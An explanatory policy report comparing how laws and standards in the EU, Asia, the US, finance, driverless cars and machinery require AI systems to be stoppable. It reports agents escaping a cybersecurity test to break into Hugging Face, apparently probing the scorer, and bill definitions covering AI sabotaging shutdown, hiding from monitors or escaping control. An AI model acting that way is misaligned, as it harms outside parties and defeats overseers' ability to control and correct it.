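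The Act is more likely to affect the retailer through the model it rents. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one suited to many different tasks, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office may talk to the provider first, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding and close the matter. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice for these models also commit to withdrawing a model if necessary when its risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves when this applies.

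Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment that postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason given in the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that the technical standards that are supposed to show providers how to comply were late. A standard could still define a safe state or set a time limit for particular kinds of system. Until one does, the ambulance service and its supplier have to decide for themselves how fast a stop needs to be.

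### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has covered emergency shutdown since 2020, and it lets officials order a shutdown without requiring anyone to build a shutdown function. The science minister may publish protective measures that include such a function and recommend that companies adopt them. The head of any central government agency may request that a developer, provider or user activate an emergency shutdown when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. A company that ignored the minister's recommendation might argue that lacking a shutdown function is good cause.

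Imminent harm is one of the few triggers in Perez's survey that does not depend on a company's judgement. But he doubts the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution is responsible for preparing to use it. If an AI system began misdirecting ambulances, several ministries could act, but each might assume another already was.

Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, adds no power to halt a running system. Providers of high-impact AI must assign people to oversee it, and the science minister may order a company to stop or correct a violation, but only after an investigation. The act mentions emergency shutdown only once, in a provision for funding research into how it might work.

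Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the national instrument that most completely divides responsibility for a stop. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly use technical measures to fix, suspend or recall the system, and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help resolve it. State agencies may require a suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary, even if the company has not failed to act.

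Vietnam's law requires less of deployers than the EU AI Act does. A hospital that noticed its triage software making dangerous mistakes would have to report them, but this provision does not require it to stop using the software. The provision also applies only after a serious incident has occurred. Systems already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance. During that time, the state authority may request their suspension if it finds a risk of serious harm, even if no serious incident has occurred.

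China's rules mainly cover content and services. Under its 2026 rules on human-like AI services, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop providing it. Regulators can order the service to stop if the provider refuses to correct a problem. The provider must also set security requirements in advance for closing the service and notify users before it ends, though in an emergency there might be little time to warn them.

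### American law and voluntary guidance

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. A June 2026 executive order directs officials to design a voluntary scheme that would let the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners. The section that sets up the scheme expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The White House Accord that six AI companies signed in September has no provision for halting a system either.

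California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this raises the risk of catastrophe. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Perez objects that neither law gives the officials who receive these reports any power to interrupt the model or ensures that they have the expertise to respond.

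California's AI Transparency Act sets the firmest deadline in the table. If a provider learns that a business customer has altered the provider's system so that it can no longer mark content as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours. That customer must stop using the system, but all other copies keep running.

Two California bills would have gone further. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of very large models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of the model, its training and any versions of it under their control. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would carry out a shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill also covered operators of large computing clusters in some circumstances.

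The PAUSE Act would have required companion chatbots, programs that people talk to for company, to stop replying if a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours. The chatbot could have resumed only after a human moderator had reviewed the messages and decided what to do. This is the clearest restart rule in Perez's survey, though the moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator, which has an interest in resuming the conversation. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires the operator to end a conversation.

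Voluntary guidance goes further in places. In its AI Risk Management Framework (MANAGE 2.4), NIST, the US standards institute, recommends that organisations have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and that they assign responsibility for these mechanisms. Perez writes that the mechanisms should be "in place and applied", so a plan on paper would not be enough. A retailer that followed this advice would have most of what it needs for a stop owner, except a time limit and a restart rule.

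The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, only suggests that an organisation consider a rollback plan, a way to turn off features, and instructions telling users when and how to override the system. Perez finds nothing in the standard that requires a system to be stoppable, so the retailer should not accept a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that the supplier can stop the agent. It would be more useful to ask the supplier how long a rollback, or switching off a feature, takes to reach every place where the system runs, which Microsoft's internal standard requires developers to state.

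### The AI Kill Switch Act

According to Perez, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with one cosponsor, Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. The bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and had not become law by early October.

The version that Lieu published for the U.S. House of Representatives covers only very large businesses. A company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that includes one. It must also offer the technology to others through an online service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. The largest model developers would meet these conditions, and a big software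 firm that builds agents on someone else's model might too, but the retailer would not. A company that only publishes a model's weights for others to download might not be covered either, because it runs no service. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, so coverage could change.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to:

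- stop inference (running the model)
- terminate users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The bill does not define a shutdown or explain how it differs from stopping inference. If the retailer's agent ran on a covered company's model, each of these measures could stop the agent from making its next decision, but none would freeze the retailer's payment queue or end a script the agent had already started on the retailer's server. Suspending one account would at least avoid interrupting service for the provider's other customers.

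The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk, but the final rule might leave them out. The measures range from throttling the system to shutting it down completely, with disabling a capability and suspending the system in between. They also include moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The measures resemble the framework that O'Brien and colleagues published in 2023, and the bill uses their term, "deployment corrections".

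### How an order would work

The Secretary could order a company to act only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Three kinds of incident would count even if no one was hurt: a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitor, or escaping its operator's control in pursuit of an unintended goal. The bill also covers unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

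The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then order action in proportion to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then verify this by audit, inspection or other means. The EU AI Act, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to check that a system has stopped.

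A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and failing to answer would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore keep a system off for a week before the petition was decided. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Penalties can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in revenue from the technology would lose all of it in 25 days. Much larger companies would feel this less, but keeping a model running in violation of an order would still be expensive for them.

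The bill is more lenient about a stop control that does not work. A technical defect that puts a company in breach does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If a provider's shutdown control failed when it was needed, the provider might avoid any penalty by repairing it three weeks later, unless a court or the Secretary read the exception narrowly. The bill does not require drills, which would be the obvious way to find such a defect sooner.

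The bill also names no responsible individual and sets no deadline in hours for the halt. After an order, the company must preserve its records, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable". The Secretary could presumably put a deadline in a particular order. But a company could require three executives to agree before anyone used its shutdown control and still meet the bill's requirement to have one.

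The reporting rule may be too slow for officials' power to issue orders to be of much use. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, compared with the 24 hours that California and New York allow when lives are at risk. Officials might not learn of an emergency until it was over, unless they heard from someone else.

### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in

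The bill's text is dated 13 July 2026, the day OpenAI's agents last acted inside Hugging Face and a week before OpenAI traced the attack to them. Lieu therefore probably did not have this incident in mind when he excluded anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion might well have applied, because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke out.

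OpenAI could have argued that the test was still running and that the agents were attacking Hugging Face because of the test. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment but does not define "other structured testing". A lawyer could claim this phrase covers tests whose environment turned out not to be controlled.

The government could have answered that a break-in at another company is not part of a test. Once the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, they were acting on a real business that had not agreed to take part. This reading seems more sensible, because the exclusion is presumably meant to let developers provoke bad behaviour safely, and it is no longer safe once it reaches outsiders. But the wording leaves this unsettled, and a company facing $20 million a day would have good reason to contest the government's reading.

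The government would also have had to show that the break-in was a covered incident. No reported damage figure comes near $100 million, so the government would probably have relied on loss of control. Perez cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI had not intended them to do this by attacking another company. However, the bill's definition of loss of control repeats the exclusion for structured testing, so the same dispute would have arisen again.

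Even on the government's reading, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which had ended the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Under the bill's 15-day rule, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report the attack. An order might still have helped to stop related models and prevent another test from starting. Congress could remove the doubt about the exclusion by limiting it to events that stay inside the test environment and affect only those who have agreed to take part.

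### Should governments be able to order a stop?

Governments already use existing laws to stop AI systems. In June, US officials used an export control to take Fable 5 offline. A dedicated law could require officials to identify an incident, choose a proportionate response and answer to a court. A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards probably would not count as an incident under the Kill Switch Act, so the bill might not have authorised the June order. Officials could still have used export controls unless Congress had also restricted that use.

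A public power to halt AI systems also covers cases where a company refuses to stop a dangerous system because it is profitable. Agencies and governments ordered about a quarter of the stops in Perez's study of AI incidents. In one of his examples, the US aviation regulator grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. The regulator acted on preliminary evidence.

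AI regulators lack much of the evidence that aviation regulators have. As Perez explains, aviation regulators have their own engineers, airlines must by law report safety problems, and independent investigators examine accidents. AI regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate models, and they rely largely on what developers tell them. Even with the same legal power as an aviation regulator, an AI regulator could easily stop the wrong system or hesitate to stop the right one.

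A mistaken government order would also do more damage than a mistaken stop by the retailer's duty manager, because it could affect every customer of a model at once. The Kill Switch Act only partly addresses this risk. The Secretary would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rule, but an individual order would have to be proportionate only to the incident. The bill does not expressly require weighing the effects of the stop itself on customers such as an ambulance service that depends on the model.

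An official could also abuse this power by threatening to switch off a company's best product, perhaps to win a concession on something else. Under the bill, the Secretary who issued an order would also judge the company's petition against it, and the order would have no expiry date. The report to Congress and the appeals court offer some protection, but a court case could take far longer than a company can afford to keep its main product offline. Perez recommends that an order lapse after a few days unless the Secretary renews it with fresh evidence, which would make the power harder to misuse.

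A regulator must also decide where to send the order. Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors inside them and the power supply. No AI law in his survey covers the server running the agent's program, the processors or the power supply. He would let regulators send emergency orders to computing companies, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. Regulators would then need working contacts at every company, a set sequence for calling them, and a way to check that each stop had worked.

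Perez cites a 2024 proposal by Aarne, Fist and Withers to build the control into AI chips, which would need a licence and stop working unless somebody renewed it. This reverses the usual default, because a system would halt if officials did nothing. It would help against a developer that refused to obey an order. But a clerical delay could shut down a system that was working well, and whoever controlled the renewals would have great power over the industry.

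Government orders are most useful when a company refuses to act or a fault spreads across several companies. In those cases, a decision within hours or days can still prevent a lot of harm, and a public authority can make people act who would otherwise argue about whose job it was. An order would come too late for a fault like the retailer's, which has to end within ten minutes. For such faults, a legislature could do more good by requiring the company to name the person on duty and measure its time to halt in regular drills. None of the laws in the table requires both.

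## Stop rules in finance, road vehicles and machinery

An investment firm that lets an AI model trade shares in the EU must be able to cancel the model's waiting orders at once, and its systems must raise an alert within five seconds of unexpected trading. Both duties come from older rules on trading by computer rather than the AI Act, and those rules set several requirements that AI laws leave companies to decide. The AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator.

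### How EU trading firms stop an algorithm

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, covers firms whose software decides, for example, when to place an order, at what price or for how many shares. Under Article 12, these firms must be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders (offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted) on every exchange they use. They must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so they can cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling everyone else's.

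The regulation calls this ability "kill functionality". ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer to a question about Article 12, allows a firm with several trading systems to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button. One decision must be enough to withdraw all the orders, or any part of them, at once. The retailer's control works similarly when it freezes the payment queue and revokes the agent's credential together.

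The regulation is less clear about who makes that decision. Article 2 requires compliance staff to have either direct access to the kill function or contact at all times with somebody who has it. The firm must also have a policy on using the function. But a firm could apparently meet both requirements while letting only the head trader order a cancellation. A compliance officer might then have access to the kill function at night without permission to use it.

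One of the regulation's recitals also calls for less dependence on any single person or unit. Having a named stop owner would be compatible with this if the role were covered by a rota with a deputy, like the retailer's.

Under Article 16, the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control team that does not report to that trader must both monitor trading in real time. ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent enough for the risk control role. The firm must also test its out-of-hours contact procedures periodically, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. The retailer's midnight call to its own duty manager would serve the same purpose.

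The five-second limit runs from the event to the alert, so it includes detection time, which most promises about stopping AI systems leave out. After the alert, the regulation requires action "as soon as possible" but sets no fixed limit. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, five seconds would have cost about $850,000, and two more minutes spent deciding what to do would have cost another $20 million.

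### Limits that work without a decision

Firms can't rely on a person to catch every fault in time, so Article 15 also requires automatic limits on the price, value and size of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Under the same article, a trading system that has repeated a strategy a preset number of times must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

This is the kind of restart rule that Perez looked for in AI laws and did not find. It is weak because the regulation does not specify what evidence the employee needs, or require the employee to be independent of the trader whose algorithm tripped the limit. ESMA partly fills the gap by expecting firms to treat these limits as "hard blocks", which a trader may not override, even with somebody else's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the settings. It also expects the risk and compliance teams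 to take part in any change to the settings.

A firm may send an order that its limits have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, and the exception must be temporary and cover only that trade. The risk management team must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it. The retailer could use the same procedure for a large refund that its hourly cap has held back.

Trading software often splits a large order into many small ones, each of which may be within the limit even if the total is far above it. ESMA therefore requires firms to check the total as well, partly to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. The same problem can arise with AI agents. Suppose the retailer requires an employee to approve refunds above €500. An agent that pays a customer €900 in ten instalments of €90 would never need approval, so the retailer should apply the limit to each order's total refunds.

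### Testing the shutdown

A trading firm must review and test its business continuity arrangements every year, including its plans for shutting down an algorithm and managing the orders and investments that remain. It must also be able to shut the algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, which is roughly what reaching a safe state means in a market. The AI Act does not require an annual test of whether a system can reach a safe state.

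The firm must also test its systems and controls, including the kill function, at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest volume of trades it handled in the previous six months. This is sensible because a fault that produces a flood of orders may also clog the channel that cancels them. If the retailer's busiest hour in six months had 400 refunds, an equivalent drill would stop the agent while it was requesting 800 an hour. The tests must not affect live trading, so a firm could pass every year and still have a control that fails in its live system, perhaps because somebody changed a password there.

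### Who controls a supplier's software

Many firms trade with software they did not write, but the regulation still holds them fully responsible for it. ESMA expects their contracts to let them suspend or end the trading "without dependence on the third-party provider’s consent or intervention". Duffus and May warn banks about older contracts that give the customer no such power, and a trading firm would have trouble justifying one to its regulator.

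Brokers and exchanges can also stop a firm's orders. When a trader reaches an exchange through a broker's connection, the broker must check the trader's orders separately and be able to stop them. Exchanges have their own kill function under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). An exchange can use it when a member cannot delete orders through its own systems and asks for help, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator suspends a member.

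A trading firm that loses control of its software can therefore still have its orders cancelled. The retailer would have similar protection if its payment service agreed beforehand to cancel queued refunds when the duty manager phoned, even if the retailer's systems were down.

The United States takes a different approach in Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that have access to an exchange or give customers access. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) explains that the broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of its risk controls, with limited exceptions. A customer therefore can't switch off the checks on its own orders. SEC staff guidance adds that only authorised people may have access to the trading technology, and that surveillance staff must receive trade reports immediately.

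A broker may buy its risk controls from an independent supplier, but the National Law Review reports that the broker must keep exclusive control of them and investigate how they work rather than rely only on the supplier's assurances. The SEC's staff allow a broker to hand particular regulatory controls to a customer only if the customer is also a broker, is better placed to run them, and is not trading for its own account, which would let it profit by loosening them.

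The rule also requires the broker's chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply. This makes the chief executive answerable for having a working system, but it doesn't require anyone to be on duty to stop it. Knight Capital was already subject to the rule in August 2012 but had no procedure for halting its router.

### What supervisors have found

Some firms' arrangements remain unclear despite binding rules. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) assessed ten firms that trade with their own money against the British version of the EU regulation. All ten had adequate limits on orders before they reached the market. But some firms had not properly defined or documented who owned their controls, and some lists of algorithms omitted the people approved to operate them.

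The better lists recorded each algorithm's purpose, owner, approved operators and markets, and some added its risk limits. A retailer making its first register of agents could use the same headings. The FCA later disclosed in its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required two firms to provide attestations, or formal confirmations of progress.

These findings are limited evidence about stopping, because the FCA mainly reviewed the firms' own assessments, supporting documents and answers, and published no figures on how quickly anyone could cancel their orders. EU regulators reached a similar view of order limits in 2024, after a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. ESMA found that most firms had built the limits into their trading, but that practices differed and were not always robust. If specialist firms still have unclear ownership after seven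 years under a detailed rule, companies that have only just begun to use agents probably do too.

American bank supervisors have given less direction on AI. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models, such as those that score loan applicants. Duffus and May report that the new guidance is non-binding and excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that the technology is new and changing quickly. The regulators promised to ask banks how they use AI. For now, they expect each bank to manage generative and agentic AI systems through its own risk procedures.

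Duffus and May also write that regulators have made clear that a named person must be accountable when AI goes wrong. They cite no rule requiring this, and non-binding guidance that excludes agents could hardly impose such a requirement. A large US bank's trading software might therefore be subject to the strict controls of Rule 15c3-5, while no specific stop rule covers an agent that phones its customers about overdue debts. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, bankers rated debt collection as the function where AI poses the greatest risk of harm to customers, about ten percentage points ahead of lending.

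The regulators' caution is partly justified, because detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months could soon be out of date. But a duty to name the person who can switch off an agent would not depend on how the agent works.

### Driverless cars in California

California lets officials outside a driverless-car company order its cars away from an area. Under Assembly Bill 1777 (AB 1777), a 2024 state law, an emergency official such as a fire commander can send the company an electronic message marking out the area. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. The duty began in July 2026, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted regulations that year to implement the law.

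The message goes to the manufacturer, the company that equipped the car to drive itself. One message can redirect a whole fleet, without a firefighter having to find the right control on each car. But the company must be able to receive and act on the message at any hour, so it needs either staff on duty or software that passes the order on automatically.

The two-minute limit excludes the time the commander takes to notice a problem and mark out the area. It also appears to apply to how long the company takes to instruct its cars, not how long the last car takes to leave. At 30 km/h a car covers a kilometre in two minutes, so one near the edge of a fire could leave almost at once, but one stuck behind a fire engine could take much longer.

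The order is to leave or stay away because a halted car is not always safe. A car that stops across a fire station's entrance can do more harm than one that keeps moving.

The duty is too new for there to be good evidence of how well companies perform it. A useful record would show when the company received each message, when it instructed its cars and when the last car left the area. If the DMV collected only the first two times, it would miss cases where a company met the deadline but its cars kept blocking fire engines.

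### Emergency stops on machines

Under machinery law, anyone close enough to a machine can stop it. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, replaces a 2006 directive that has very similar rules on emergency stops. It requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop device that people can see, recognise and reach quickly. It exempts hand-held machines and those on which such a device would not reduce the risk.

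The emergency stop device must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. The regulation sets no time limit in seconds, which makes sense because it covers machines as different as bread slicers and paper mills. As under the ISO standard, releasing the device must not itself restart the machine.

These duties do not depend on whether the machine contains AI. The AI Act's requirements for AI inside products are narrower and apply only if the AI system is a safety component of the product and an outside body must check that the product complies. In July 2026 the European Union amended the definition of a safety component, which now covers only AI intended by its provider to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that only improves performance or convenience does not count.

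Suppose a warehouse robot uses one AI system to plan the quickest route and another to stop its arm when somebody comes close. Only the second would be a safety component. The AI Act's rule on stop buttons would probably not cover the route planner, even if it sent the robot into a shelf, but machinery law would still require the robot to have an emergency stop.

The amendment also changes the Machinery Regulation. It appears to move machinery into the group of products whose AI is, for most purposes, not directly governed by the AI Act. The safety laws for those products are supposed to eventually adopt requirements matching the AI Act's main ones, including human oversight, which covers the stop button in Article 14. A manufacturer would then find its duties in one law, though it may have to wait to learn exactly what they are.

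| | Trading firms (EU) | Driverless cars (California) | Machinery (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the control | The firm, whose compliance staff must have access to it or to somebody who has | An emergency official gives the order and the manufacturer carries it out | Anyone who can reach the device |
| What it does | Cancels unexecuted orders | Sends cars out of an area or keeps them away | Stops the dangerous process |
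| How fast | Alert within five seconds, and immediate cancellation once somebody decides | Two minutes from receipt of the message | As quickly as possible |
| Testing | Shutdown plans every year, and controls at twice the recent peak load | None in the two-minute duty itself | Manufacturer's checks before sale |
| Restart | A designated employee, after a system trips its repetition limit | None in the two-minute duty itself | Releasing the device only permits a restart |

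### What carries over to AI agents

One objection to copying these rules for AI agents is that each rule stops something with clear boundaries. An unexecuted order is in one exchange's order book, and the exchange can confirm the cancellation. A car is in one place. Within a minute, an agent may have sent emails, changed another company's records and started a script on a rented server, and none of the companies running those systems has to answer to the person who stops the agent.

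The kill function cannot cancel an order that somebody has already accepted, so trading firms also need a plan for any investments left over. Even with a kill function, Knight Capital would have had unwanted shares to sell, but its staff would at least have known what the firm held and where to sell it. By contrast, a company whose agent has sent a confidential file to strangers may not know how many of them have read it, and it can't undo the disclosure.

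An exchange also sets the terms on which its members connect, can tell who sent each order, and can cut a member off. Most places where agents act have no organisation with these powers. An agent with a web browser might use a hotel's booking page, a bank and a public forum in the same task, and no single organisation can do this across all three. Each site has its own way of cancelling an action, if it has one.

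The five-second alert would be hard to apply to many other kinds of harm. Software can compare an order's price or size with a limit almost instantly. It can check a refund agent's total payments in the same way, so a similar deadline would be reasonable for those. But an employee may need ten minutes to work out whether a particular customer deserved a refund. A single legal deadline for all agents would be either too slow for payments or impossible to meet for judgements like this.

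Other features carry over easily because they concern people and contracts, and do not require an agent's effects to stay in one place. A deployer can insist on the right to suspend a supplier's agent without the supplier's consent. It can have the agent monitored by someone who does not report to the manager whose targets the agent helps to meet. It can also label every action with the agent and task that produced it, test its own night-time phone numbers, and test the agent's stop control at twice the usual load.

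Companies can also create some of the missing boundaries. The retailer's frozen payment queue already works much like an order book, since each pending refund is recorded and can be cancelled. If an agent's emails and database changes also had to wait in a queue for a minute or two, the duty manager could cancel those as well. The delay would matter little for a refund agent, but it would be a serious problem for an agent that has to respond to a cyberattack within seconds.

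Lawmakers could therefore start with the actions that are easiest to contain. They could require a tested stop and a time limit for agents that move money, place orders or control equipment, where an institution at the other end can already confirm a cancellation. For an agent with free use of the web, limiting in advance what it can reach would be more realistic.
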